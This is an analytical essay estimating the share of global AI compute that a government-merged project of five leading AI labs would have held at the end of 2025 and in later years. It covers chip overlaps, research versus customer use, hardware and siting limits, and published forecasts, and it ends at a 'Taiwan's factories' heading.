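The newer customs study puts 72% of the compute sold from 2022 through June 2026 in the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, gives an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, so the share of the stock at the end of 2025 must have been below 72%. How far below depends on how many chips companies sold in those six months. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about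 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, companies sold about 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026, and the American share at the end of 2025 was about 68%.

Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, lists yearly shares from the same study of 60% to 63% for 2022 to 2024 and 72% for 2025. Weighting these by each year's sales also gives about 68%, though this is not independent evidence. A count of individual sites cannot yet establish the combined share, because Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

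The last two rows of the table overlap heavily, so their shares can't be added. SpaceX's 554,000 H100e could be included in the hyperscalers' total, because both figures count compute by owner and SpaceX is not one of the five hyperscalers. That would raise the owner share from 71% to about 74%.

### Chips that are easy to count twice

Chips are most likely to be counted twice when a merger includes both a lab and the company that rents chips to it. If the government merged Anthropic with all of Google rather than with DeepMind alone, adding Google's 3.42 million H100e (approximately) to the 1.19 million Anthropic used would give 4.61 million, but some of Anthropic's chips were Google's. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2, so its other chips came to only about 650,000 H100e, rented mainly from Google and Amazon. The overlap could be no larger than that, so the combined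 total would be between 4.0 and 4.6 million. The sum for the five labs has no such overlap.

SpaceX created a similar overlap in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. By mid-year the two sites had about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these were left for SpaceXAI. Crediting SpaceXAI with the full 1.4 million and Anthropic with everything it rented would count the rented compute twice. The deal doesn't affect the December 2025 figures, because SpaceX signed it five months later.

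A lease between two labs in the merger doesn't change their combined total, but it can change how much the largest lab gains from the merger. If that lab already rents chips from a smaller one, the merger multiplies its compute by less. Leases to outsiders do reduce the total. SpaceX has agreed to rent some capacity to Reflection AI, a startup outside the five. It has also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, from October 2026. Those chips stay in the five-lab total if Google gives them to DeepMind, but not if it rents them to cloud customers.

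### How far off the total could be

The intervals for DeepMind, Anthropic and MSL extend further above their medians than below them, so the median of the combined total is about 6.2 million, slightly higher than the 6.13 million found by adding the medians. This difference is trivial compared with the width of the intervals.

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, some of them will cancel, and a 90% interval for the sum is about 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, or 32% to 47% of a running stock of 16 million. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends gives a wider range, from 4.3 to 8.8 million (27% to 55%), but the total would reach either end only if every estimate were far off in the same direction. The right range is probably closer to the narrower one, although the errors are not fully independent because Epoch AI used the same estimates of Nvidia's sales and installation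 delays for several labs.

DeepMind is the largest source of uncertainty in the merged share. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind accounts for 32% to 67% of Google's running compute, or 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e. With the other labs at their medians, the merged share would range from 35% to 43%. Better data would narrow this range but would not determine how much compute a merger would bring in, because DeepMind is a division of Google and has whatever compute Google assigns to it. Google could move chips to its cloud business before a takeover, or the government could demand more chips than DeepMind had been using. The same is true of MSL and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have contracts for most of their compute, so what they are entitled to is at least documented.

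Whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to serve the labs' models matters less. Microsoft's may amount to about 25% of OpenAI's compute, or 0.44 million H100e, and including them would raise the merged share from 38% to 41%. The estimate for Anthropic already includes comparable chips, which make up about 10% of its total, and removing them would lower the merged share by less than one percentage point.

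Estimates of the world stock vary too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100e, which would make the five labs' share 36%. Epoch AI has also made large revisions to its own counts. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data, it raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36% in January 2026 and cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March. The *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data reports that in April Epoch AI found it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total in those data by about 1 million H100e.

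Such revisions can have little effect on the merged share, because the labs use many of the chips in question and their total changes along with the world total. Suppose the 36% increase for TPUs was a mistake and Google has about 1 million fewer H100e than Epoch AI now estimates. The estimate for DeepMind would fall by about 0.3 million and the world total by 1 million. The five labs would then have 5.8 million of the 19 million H100e sold, which is still 31%. An error in chips that the labs don't use, like the one involving Oracle, changes only the world total. Counting 21 million H100e sold instead of 20 million would lower the labs' share from 31% to 29%.

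## How much of the merged compute one project could use

If the five leading labs had merged at the end of 2025, the project would have had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the AI compute running worldwide. If it had kept serving the labs' customers, its usable share would have been about 19%.

### Research and serving customers

OpenAI's even split between research and serving users in 2025 left it roughly 0.87 million H100e for research. The simplest estimate applies the same split to all five labs:

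> 6.13 million × 0.5 ≈ 3.07 million H100e
>
> 3.07 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 19%

The merger gain is still 3.5, because the same deduction applies to OpenAI.

The split between research and inference can change a lot in a year, even at one lab. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $4 billion on training and research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so about 69% of that spending went to training and research. OpenAI's cost of revenue, probably mostly the cost of running its models for users, then rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot.

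Research has taken a growing share of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research made up 60%. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending and free users for at most another 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If all five labs could devote 66% of their compute to research, the merged project could use 25% of the world's AI compute.

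There is also weak evidence that DeepMind uses most of its compute for research. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's accounts that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for research at the end of 2025, which would be nearly two-thirds of its total. So 19% may be a little low.

A lab can also train models at night on chips that serve users during the day, because fewer customers are active at night. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of Project Rainier's chips serve users, and that Anthropic trains models on some of them in the evening and pauses the training during the day. If a merged project could do this with a third of its serving chips for eight hours a night, it would gain an average of 0.34 million H100e, or about 2% of the world's running compute.

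### Ending public service

A project that stopped serving the public altogether could use all 6.13 million H100e for research, which would double the usable share to 38%, but it would lose the revenue. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At those rates the two companies would together lose about $90 billion a year, and probably more, since OpenAI's revenue was growing fast.

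Whether the project would gain compute by ending a lab's service to customers depends on how profitable that service is. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had about $10.8 billion of revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That money could rent about 4.5 times as much compute as the customers were using. OpenAI's service was much less profitable. Its gross margin in the first quarter was 39%, or about 64 cents of gross profit for every dollar spent on serving users. If most of that spending was on compute, stopping the service would free more compute than the lost profit could rent.

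But money can't always buy chips quickly. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A government that wanted more research compute within weeks might shut down even a profitable service. If it were planning over several years, it would do better to keep the service and spend the profit on chips.

The government would also have to pay bills that customers had been covering. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver all the capacity, and Anthropic can't get out of most of them. Cutting off only the free users would be cheaper, but at Anthropic that would make at most 7% of the compute available.

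### The rest of Google's and Meta's chips

The project would get more compute if the government took over all of Google and Meta, not just their labs. Besides DeepMind's chips, Google had about 1.1 million H100e serving outside cloud customers at the end of 2025 and 0.7 million running its other products, such as search and advertising. Meta had about 0.83 million running its recommender systems and other core business.

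Together this comes to about 2.7 million H100e. The merged total may already include up to 0.65 million of that, as chips Anthropic rents from Google. Taking everything would therefore add 2.0 to 2.7 million H100e, or 13% to 17% of the world's running compute. A project that also stopped serving the public entirely could then use 51% to 55% of it.

The cost would be very high, since Meta's advertising business alone brings in over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. However, the project could leave the companies enough chips to run smaller recommender models, which would probably choose somewhat less interesting posts and advertisements but keep the services working. Google's cloud customers would have a harder time, because many of them run their own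 products on the chips they rent.

### Chips that need different software

The five labs use several kinds of chips. If DeepMind's chip mix matched Google's and MSL's matched Meta's, Nvidia chips made up 58% to 68% of the merged compute at the end of 2025. Google's TPUs made up 19% to 30%, Amazon's Trainium about 9% and AMD's chips about 3%. The ranges are wide because Anthropic doesn't disclose how many of its non-Trainium chips are TPUs and how many are Nvidia's.

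Small programs called kernels tell a chip how to carry out a model's mathematical operations. Kernels for Nvidia chips usually rely on CUDA, software that Nvidia has been improving since 2006, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment*. These kernels don't run on TPUs or Trainium chips. To port a model, engineers have to translate or rewrite the kernels and divide the model among the new chips to suit their memory and links. They then check that the model still gives the right answers and tune it until it runs fast enough to be worth using.

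Anthropic told investors that moving its models to a new type of chip had taken dozens of engineers 6 to 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*. It said its Claude Mythos Preview model did the work for an AMD chip in about three days. The three days covered only one model and only prompt processing, the stage at which a model reads its input. Anthropic hasn't said how fast the model ran on the AMD chip compared with Nvidia's chips, and it had an incentive to impress these investors because it was about to sell them shares. But OpenAI's Philippe Tillet gave a similar account in July 2026, saying that a single engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's new racks.

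Anthropic is the best evidence that one organisation can use a mixed pool of chips. It manages Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips as a single pool, with software that sends each job to the chips that suit it. According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, the company said this flexibility "took years and significant investment to build". The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic uses Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips to train Claude as well as to serve customers. A merged project would get Anthropic's software and engineers, so it would not have to start from nothing.

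Patrick Moorhead, a chip-industry analyst, told Business Insider that switching chips is harder for training a model than for running one. The project could mostly avoid this problem while it kept serving customers. For example, it could keep running Gemini for the public on TPUs while training its own models on Nvidia chips. Some new chips already suit this division. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* describes one that OpenAI designed for running models. Every chip would be in use from the first day, so the project would lose little compute to the mixed hardware.

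The loss would be larger if the project stopped serving the public, because its research would then have to use every kind of chip. But much of that research might consist of running copies of AI researchers, which is easier to move between chips than training. The problem is also growing, as Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the compute it shipped the quarter before, according to Epoch AI.

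### Data centres in different places

The merged chips would be spread across dozens of buildings, often thousands of kilometres apart. This matters most for a single large training run, where groups of chips work on different parts of the training data and combine their results into one update to the model after every step. Normally no group can start the next step until it has the update.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and an update takes two bytes for each. Each site then has to send about 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every step. A link that carries 1 terabit per second would take 16 seconds to send this. If the computing in each step took 10 seconds, the chips would spend more time idle than computing. A link of 100 terabits per second would take 0.16 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter. Distance adds little to the delay,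 because a signal in optical fibre crosses the United States in about 0.025 seconds.

The main obstacle to training one model across several data centres is the capacity of the links between them, which a well-funded project could expand. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second would support training runs at least 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and that building such links was in line with existing trends. It expected electricity to be a tighter limit. This was a projection, but Google had probably already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a network connecting its Georgia site to one in Wisconsin so that it could train models across both.

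Developers can also have the sites communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. In their tests, eight groups did about as well as with constant exchange while communicating 500 times less, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters. The company Prime Intellect later used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. That is still far smaller than the leading labs' models, so these results don't establish how well the method would work for a national project's largest run.

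Most research doesn't need such a run. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If a merged project put the same share of a year's research compute into one three-month run, the run would occupy about 1.2 million H100e. Project Rainier's Indiana campus, one of the largest at the end of 2025, had less than half of that, so the run would have needed several sites.

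The other 90% went to experiments, generating training data and other research. Thousands of small experiments can run in different buildings without exchanging anything until they finish. Copies of a finished model are even easier to spread out, because each needs only one server or a small group of servers and mostly exchanges text with its users or with other copies. Ten thousand copies working as researchers in ten data centres could do nearly the same work as they would in one. The distance between sites therefore limits the size of the project's largest training run much more than the share of the merged compute it could use.

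### Security and management

A military project would probably require security clearances. A top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year, and people who aren't American citizens generally can't get one. This would shut out many of the labs' researchers. The project would still have all of its chips but fewer good people to decide what to run on them.

Security upgrades at the data centres could take chips out of use. If the project had to shut each site for five weeks to refit it, it would lose about 10% of its compute in the first year. It could avoid some of this loss by keeping its most sensitive work in a few secure sites and leaving customers' work in the others.

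Monitoring the AI systems also uses compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for measures the company introduced in 2026. If 20% overhead means that work that took 100 chips now takes 120, the same monitoring across the project would reduce its research compute from 3.07 million H100e to 2.55 million, and the usable share from 19% to 16%. This overhead doesn't come from merging, and labs outside the project might also need to spend compute on monitoring.

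Dividing chips among researchers is difficult even within one lab. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people close to the company who said that researchers outside language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, disputed this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. But several senior people left over the company's priorities. A merged project would have researchers from five labs competing for the same chips.

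However, the project could end the duplicated work that Hadshar and Davidson describe. That would free chips for new research, though it wouldn't raise the usable share, because those chips already count as research compute. If final training runs take 9.6% of research compute at every lab, and the project keeps only the largest lab's runs, it would save about 7% of the merged research compute. Ending duplicated experiments could save more. If a quarter of all other research repeated what another lab had already done, the project would save another 23%. The quarter is only a guess, because labs rarely publish their failed experiments.

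There is some indirect evidence from two Chinese companies. A lab that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take up a larger share of its research compute. Epoch AI found that final runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax, which fits this idea, but only 12.3% at Z.ai, not much more than at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure also falls to about 12% if the training runs for its video models are left out. With so few companies, it is hard to say how much compute sharing results would save.

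The merged project could also use each lab's best methods everywhere. For example, if one lab had found a way to train a model with 20% less compute, the project could use that method on the other four labs' chips almost at once. These savings could make up for the compute lost to monitoring and refitting, but they would not replace researchers who left.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table's figures are calculations from the numbers above, not published estimates, and they use the running stock of 16 million H100e. The middle case assumes that 60% of the labs' compute goes to research, as it did at Anthropic in 2025. After accounting for monitoring, the result is 19%, the same as in the simple example. Given the uncertainty in the labs' totals, the middle case could be anywhere from 16% to 23%, but ending service to the public would make a much bigger difference.

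| Case | Assumptions | Usable compute (million H100e) | Usable share | Multiple of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half the compute serves customers; monitoring adds 20%; refitting idles 10% | 2.3 | 14% | 2.6 |
| Middle | 40% of the compute serves customers; monitoring adds 20% | 3.1 | 19% | 3.5 |
| High | No public service and no losses | 6.1 | 38% | 7.0 |
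| High, with all of Google's and Meta's chips | The same, and the project takes the parent companies' other compute | 8.1–8.8 | 51–55% | 9–10 |

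## Forecasts of the merged share and the effect of new chips

A project merged at the end of 2025 would have had 38% of the world's AI compute, but that share would soon have changed. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that pace, chips that companies bought after the merger would make up most of the stock a year later. Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how much compute a merged American project could have in 2027. In one, the project has half of the world's AI compute. In the other, it has 27 million H100e, which the United States has probably already passed.

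### From 20% to 50% in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads the race to automate AI research. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, and the White House draws up a plan in case China threatens the American lead. The government would use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share to 50%.

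The merger gain is 2.5. Before the merger, everyone else combined has four times as much compute as OpenBrain, and afterwards they have as much as the merged project. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by Romeo Dean, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, so a 2.5-fold jump equals about nine months of growth at that rate.

Dean's forecast also gives a user share for each lab, which can be used to check the 50%. The middle column of the table shows Epoch AI's later estimates divided by the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

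| Lab | End of 2024 (Dean) | End of 2025 (from Epoch AI) | End of 2027 (Dean's forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Sum | 21% | 31% | 65% |

A merger of all five labs at the end of 2027 would therefore give the project 65% of the world's compute. The gain would be 3.25, close to the gain of 3.5 at the end of 2025. AI 2027's figure of 50% is 15 percentage points lower, which leaves out almost a quarter of the labs' compute.

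In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the United States as a whole has about 70% of the world's compute, but that the government could easily integrate only 50% because the rest is in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to secure. These reasons can't fully explain the gap if the labs have 65%. Other American users would then have only 5 of the 70 points, so most of the 20 points left out would have to come from the labs, which mostly use large data centres.

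The difference in dates accounts for about half of the gap. If the five labs' share grew at a steady rate from 21% to 65%, it would be about 57% in August 2027, and OpenAI's would be about 17%. The trailing labs might also keep the chips that serve their customers. Dean expects the leading lab to use 18% of its compute to serve customers in the third quarter of 2027. If the other four used the same fraction and kept those chips, the project would have almost exactly 50%. The close match is partly luck, and the scenario doesn't give this reason, but the 50% and 65% figures can be consistent even if they refer to the same labs. Leaving out Google would have a similar effect, since the other four labs would have 49% at the end of the year.

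The plan also includes taking data centres, which some labs mostly rent. Dean expects Google to own 18% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and Meta and xAI to own 9% each. If OpenBrain rented nothing from these three companies, their data centres would raise its share from 20% to 56%. Most of Anthropic's chips would stay outside the project because they belong to Amazon. Dean's figures for xAI are slightly inconsistent. In his forecast, xAI uses only its own chips, but it has 12% of the world's compute by use and 9% by ownership. Using 9% for xAI would make the five labs' combined share 62%.

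The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. A steady rise from 21% to 65% would put the share at 31% at the end of 2025, which matches the estimate from Epoch AI's data. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e by then, and the actual figure was about 20 million. He was furthest off on xAI, which he expected to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025. It had only about 0.62 million in total at the end of the year.

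The world stock has since risen above Dean's forecast. Sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If this continues, the stock will reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later, compared with the 40 million and 100 million Dean expected. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and each H100e needs about 620 watts (the average implied by Dean's totals), OpenAI would have about 19 million H100e. This is close to Dean's forecast of 20 million, but only 14% of the larger stock. If the other labs' shares fell short by the same proportion, the five would have about 45% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 instead of 65%, and the merger gain would still be 3.25.

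### A project on the scale of Apollo

In an essay for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how large a training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027. They assume that the US government starts the project, that it pools private compute, and that its spending reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at their peaks. They do not predict or recommend such a project.

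Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, gives 0.4% for both. The Apollo figures may differ because Berg and Ho count NASA's whole budget at the time. They use the 0.8% figure, which is more generous to the merged AI project.

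The budget determines how many operations per second the project's chips could perform:

> 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 22 billion operations per second per dollar ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The sum in brackets covers three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30% more computing speed each year. The 22 billion is the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers divided by its price, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip.

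A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Berg and Ho assume that training achieves 40% of the chips' rated speed, and they double the result because the chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers:

> 1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Their other estimate starts from Nvidia's revenue. They extend the trend in its sales to American companies, which gives average hardware spending of about $230 billion a year and a total of 27 million H100e. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed, the run would be:

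> 27 million × 1,979 trillion × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho give around 3 × 10²⁹ for this estimate, but that would require the chips to achieve about 65% of their rated speed. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ fits the 40% assumption much better. A training run of that size would be about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 500 times the size of the largest run known when they wrote.

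Such a run would occupy all of the project's chips for 100 days, or 27% of a year's compute, leaving none for experiments or customers. If the project's largest run used only 9.6% of the year's compute, the share of research compute that OpenAI's final runs used in 2024, the run would be about a third of the size, or 6.5 × 10²⁸ operations. Berg and Ho also warn that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and extra chips can't remove all of that delay.

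American companies were expected to spend $230 billion a year anyway, almost as much as the Apollo-scale budget. The project would therefore have little more hardware than the private sector would have bought without it. Most of the speedup would come from putting that hardware under central control.

Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, which they say would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. They don't show how they calculated this. Merging the five labs at the end of 2025 would have given a multiple of 3.5, and pooling all the AI compute in the United States would have given about 6 if 68% of the running stock was there. A multiple of 4 to 5 would therefore require more than the labs' compute but less than the whole country's, which seems reasonable for a project that takes over the labs and some of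 the cloud companies' other chips.

### How much power 27 million H100e would need

Berg and Ho put the power needed for 27 million H100e at 7.4 gigawatts, or about 274 watts each. Their estimate is probably much too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 27 million H100e would need 30 gigawatts, which is about the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026, according to the compute forecast of *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's future in AI.

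Newer chips use less power for the same work, so 30 gigawatts is too high for 2027. Dean assumes 550 watts per H100e for that year, which he expects from Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. At that rate, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, still twice Berg and Ho's figure.

The main problem with the power estimate seems to be its use of the 40% figure for training speed. That figure is among the estimate's listed assumptions, and the result makes sense only if a chip running at 40% of its rated speed draws 40% of its full power. In practice, a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power, and a data centre needs enough capacity for the peaks. Without the 40% factor, the same calculation gives 18.5 gigawatts.

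This matters most if the project wants all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho point out that American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, enough for a 7.4-gigawatt site but not for a 15-gigawatt one. A merger is less affected because the chips it takes over already have power at their current sites. The project could also split a large training run across several sites if the links between them were fast enough.

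### Private spending has overtaken the budget

Private companies now spend far more than Berg and Ho's project would have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. This is three times the Apollo-scale budget. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone.

Only part of this money buys AI chips. Amazon also builds warehouses, and every data centre needs land and buildings. Dean estimated that AI servers' share of capital spending in 2025 would range from 48% at Amazon to 70% at Microsoft. If those shares stayed the same in 2026, the four companies would spend about $415 billion on AI servers. Berg and Ho's project would spend about $195 billion a year on hardware, less than half as much.

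The stock of chips has grown just as quickly. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If sales followed their recent trend, the total reached about 33 million by the middle of 2026, with roughly 24 million of those in the United States. The US stock probably passed 27 million in the third quarter of 2026, over a year before the date in Berg and Ho's estimate.

A project with 27 million H100e at the end of 2027 would also have a smaller share than the labs already do. Its share would be 27% if the world stock was 100 million H100e, as Dean forecast, and 20% if it was 137 million. The five labs' compute at the end of 2025 was 31% of all chips sold.

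Aschenbrenner came closer to the actual spending. In 2024 he forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027, which many readers found extreme. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about a year earlier than he forecast.

An Apollo-scale budget would now be about a quarter of the world's AI capital spending, but it would add fewer chips to the world's supply than its size suggests, because production can't increase quickly. The *Europe 2031* forecast describes chip production as close to its maximum regardless of where the chips go. A new buyer with $244 billion would mostly outbid other buyers and push up prices. That could still help the project by raising its share of the chips that would be made anyway.

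### A formula for the share after a year

If the world stock grows by a factor *g* in a year, the project's share at the end of the year is:

> new share = (old share + (*g* − 1) × share of new chips) ÷ *g*

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the project has 38. If *g* is 3, the stock grows to 300 units, of which 200 are new. If the project gets 70% of the new chips, it adds 140 units and has 178 of the 300, or 59%. If it gets only 20%, it adds 40 units and has 78, or 26%. It needs 38% of the new chips to keep its share at 38%.

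With *g* at 3, new chips make up two-thirds of the stock after one year and eight-ninths after two. If growth stays that fast for another year, the project with 70% of new chips would reach 66% of the total stock, and the one with 20% would fall to 22%. In both cases, compute from the merger would account for only about 4 percentage points of the project's share. Over several years, the project's ability to get new chips matters much more than the number it starts with.

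Slower growth makes the starting share last longer. The table shows the share after one year for a project that starts with 38%.

| Project's share of new chips | World stock grows 3 times | World stock grows 2.25 times | World stock grows 1.6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 28% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% | 45% | 43% |
| 70% | 59% | 56% | 50% |

Compute grew by a factor of 3 in 2025, and Dean forecasts growth of 2.25 times a year in the following years. *Europe 2031* forecasts the slowest growth, with limits on chipmaking equipment reducing the yearly rate to 1.25 times by 2031, measured in gigawatts. If chips also do 26% more work per watt each year, compute measured in H100e would grow about 1.6 times a year.

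The formula doesn't account for chips going out of use, which would matter more if growth slowed, especially if the merged labs had older chips than the rest of the world.

The leading labs were already taking a growing share of new chips without a merger. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This requires 30% of the new chips in the first year. If all five labs quadrupled their compute in a year while the world's total tripled, they would take 57% of new chips, and their share of world compute would rise from 38% to 51%.

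Dean's forecast requires an even larger share of new chips. In his figures, the world adds 82 million H100e in 2026 and 2027, and the five labs would have to get about 72% of them to reach a 65% share. He expects them to do this through ordinary competition, without a government project.

A merged project's later share should therefore be compared with what the separate labs would have had by then. Suppose the project got 40% of new chips. Its share would rise from 38% to 39% in a year, but the five labs might together have reached 51% without the merger. The merger would still have put the compute under one command, but the project would have less compute than the labs would have had in total.

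### What decides the project's share of new chips

A government could give its project priority for new chips. In AI 2027, the Pentagon gives its contract with OpenBrain a top-priority DX rating. A similar rating on orders placed with Nvidia would let the project buy chips before the cloud companies. OpenAI has urged the government to secure compute well before it needs it, on the model of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, because models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to install. If a government waited for a crisis, other customers would be ahead of it, and it would have to use its legal powers to go first or pay them to give up their places.

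Even with top priority, the project would struggle to get much more than 70% of the world's new chips. About 78% of the compute sold in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, so 70% of world sales would be nine-tenths of the American supply, leaving a tenth for banks, hospitals, smaller AI companies and everyone else in the country. The project could do somewhat better if it also took chips that American companies were installing abroad.

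Many of the new chips also already have buyers. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts cover much of the current and upcoming cloud market, though a lab can sometimes buy out the existing user, as Anthropic did at Colossus. In the AI 2027 scenario, China's government at first gets only 80% of the country's new chips for its central site because some companies have large orders for other uses.

The project's access to new chips would also depend on which companies joined. Google's TPUs made up perhaps a fifth of the compute sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. A project without Google would struggle to get 70% of new chips unless the government made Google sell it TPUs. It would also have to replace the chips DeepMind now gets from its parent company.

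### Lost revenue and nervous investors

The labs pay for new chips with money from customers and investors, and a merger could reduce both. Dean expects the leading company's revenue to grow from $14 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2027, while its yearly compute costs rise from $16 billion to $100 billion. Customers would then pay for all of its compute by 2027. If the merged project stopped serving them, the government would have to cover the $100 billion, and this one lab's compute would take up 41% of an Apollo-scale budget.

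Stopping public service would free chips at once, but it could therefore reduce the project's share later. Because the stock of chips is tripling each year, the project could easily have a smaller share within two years than if it had kept serving the public.

Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). After reporting their results, they and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on one day in late October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies' capital spending could reach up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma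 Wall Street trema*.

Companies that depend on investors are vulnerable to fears of a government takeover. In the AI 2027 ending where the merger goes ahead, the trailing companies accept only token payments for their compute, and in return their leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this cooperation makes the merger politically and legally possible. But shareholders who expected token payments would have little reason to fund the next data centre, and they might stop investing as soon as a merger seemed likely.

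Suppose OpenBrain got its 50% and the world stock then grew 2.25 times in a year. If investors abandoned the project and it got only 20% of new chips, its share would fall to 33%. It would fall less if investors also stopped paying for chips elsewhere, because the world stock would grow more slowly. The worst case for the project would be foreign companies buying the chips that American companies no longer wanted.

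A government could keep investors interested by paying a good price, but this would take far more than an Apollo-scale budget. If AI capital spending worldwide is about $1 trillion a year, getting 70% of new chips would cost about $700 billion a year. That is around 2.3% of American GDP, almost three times NASA's share at the height of Apollo. Spending that much would be possible in a war. The United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, according to Aschenbrenner. In peacetime the project would probably have to keep earning money from customers.

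### Taiwan's factories

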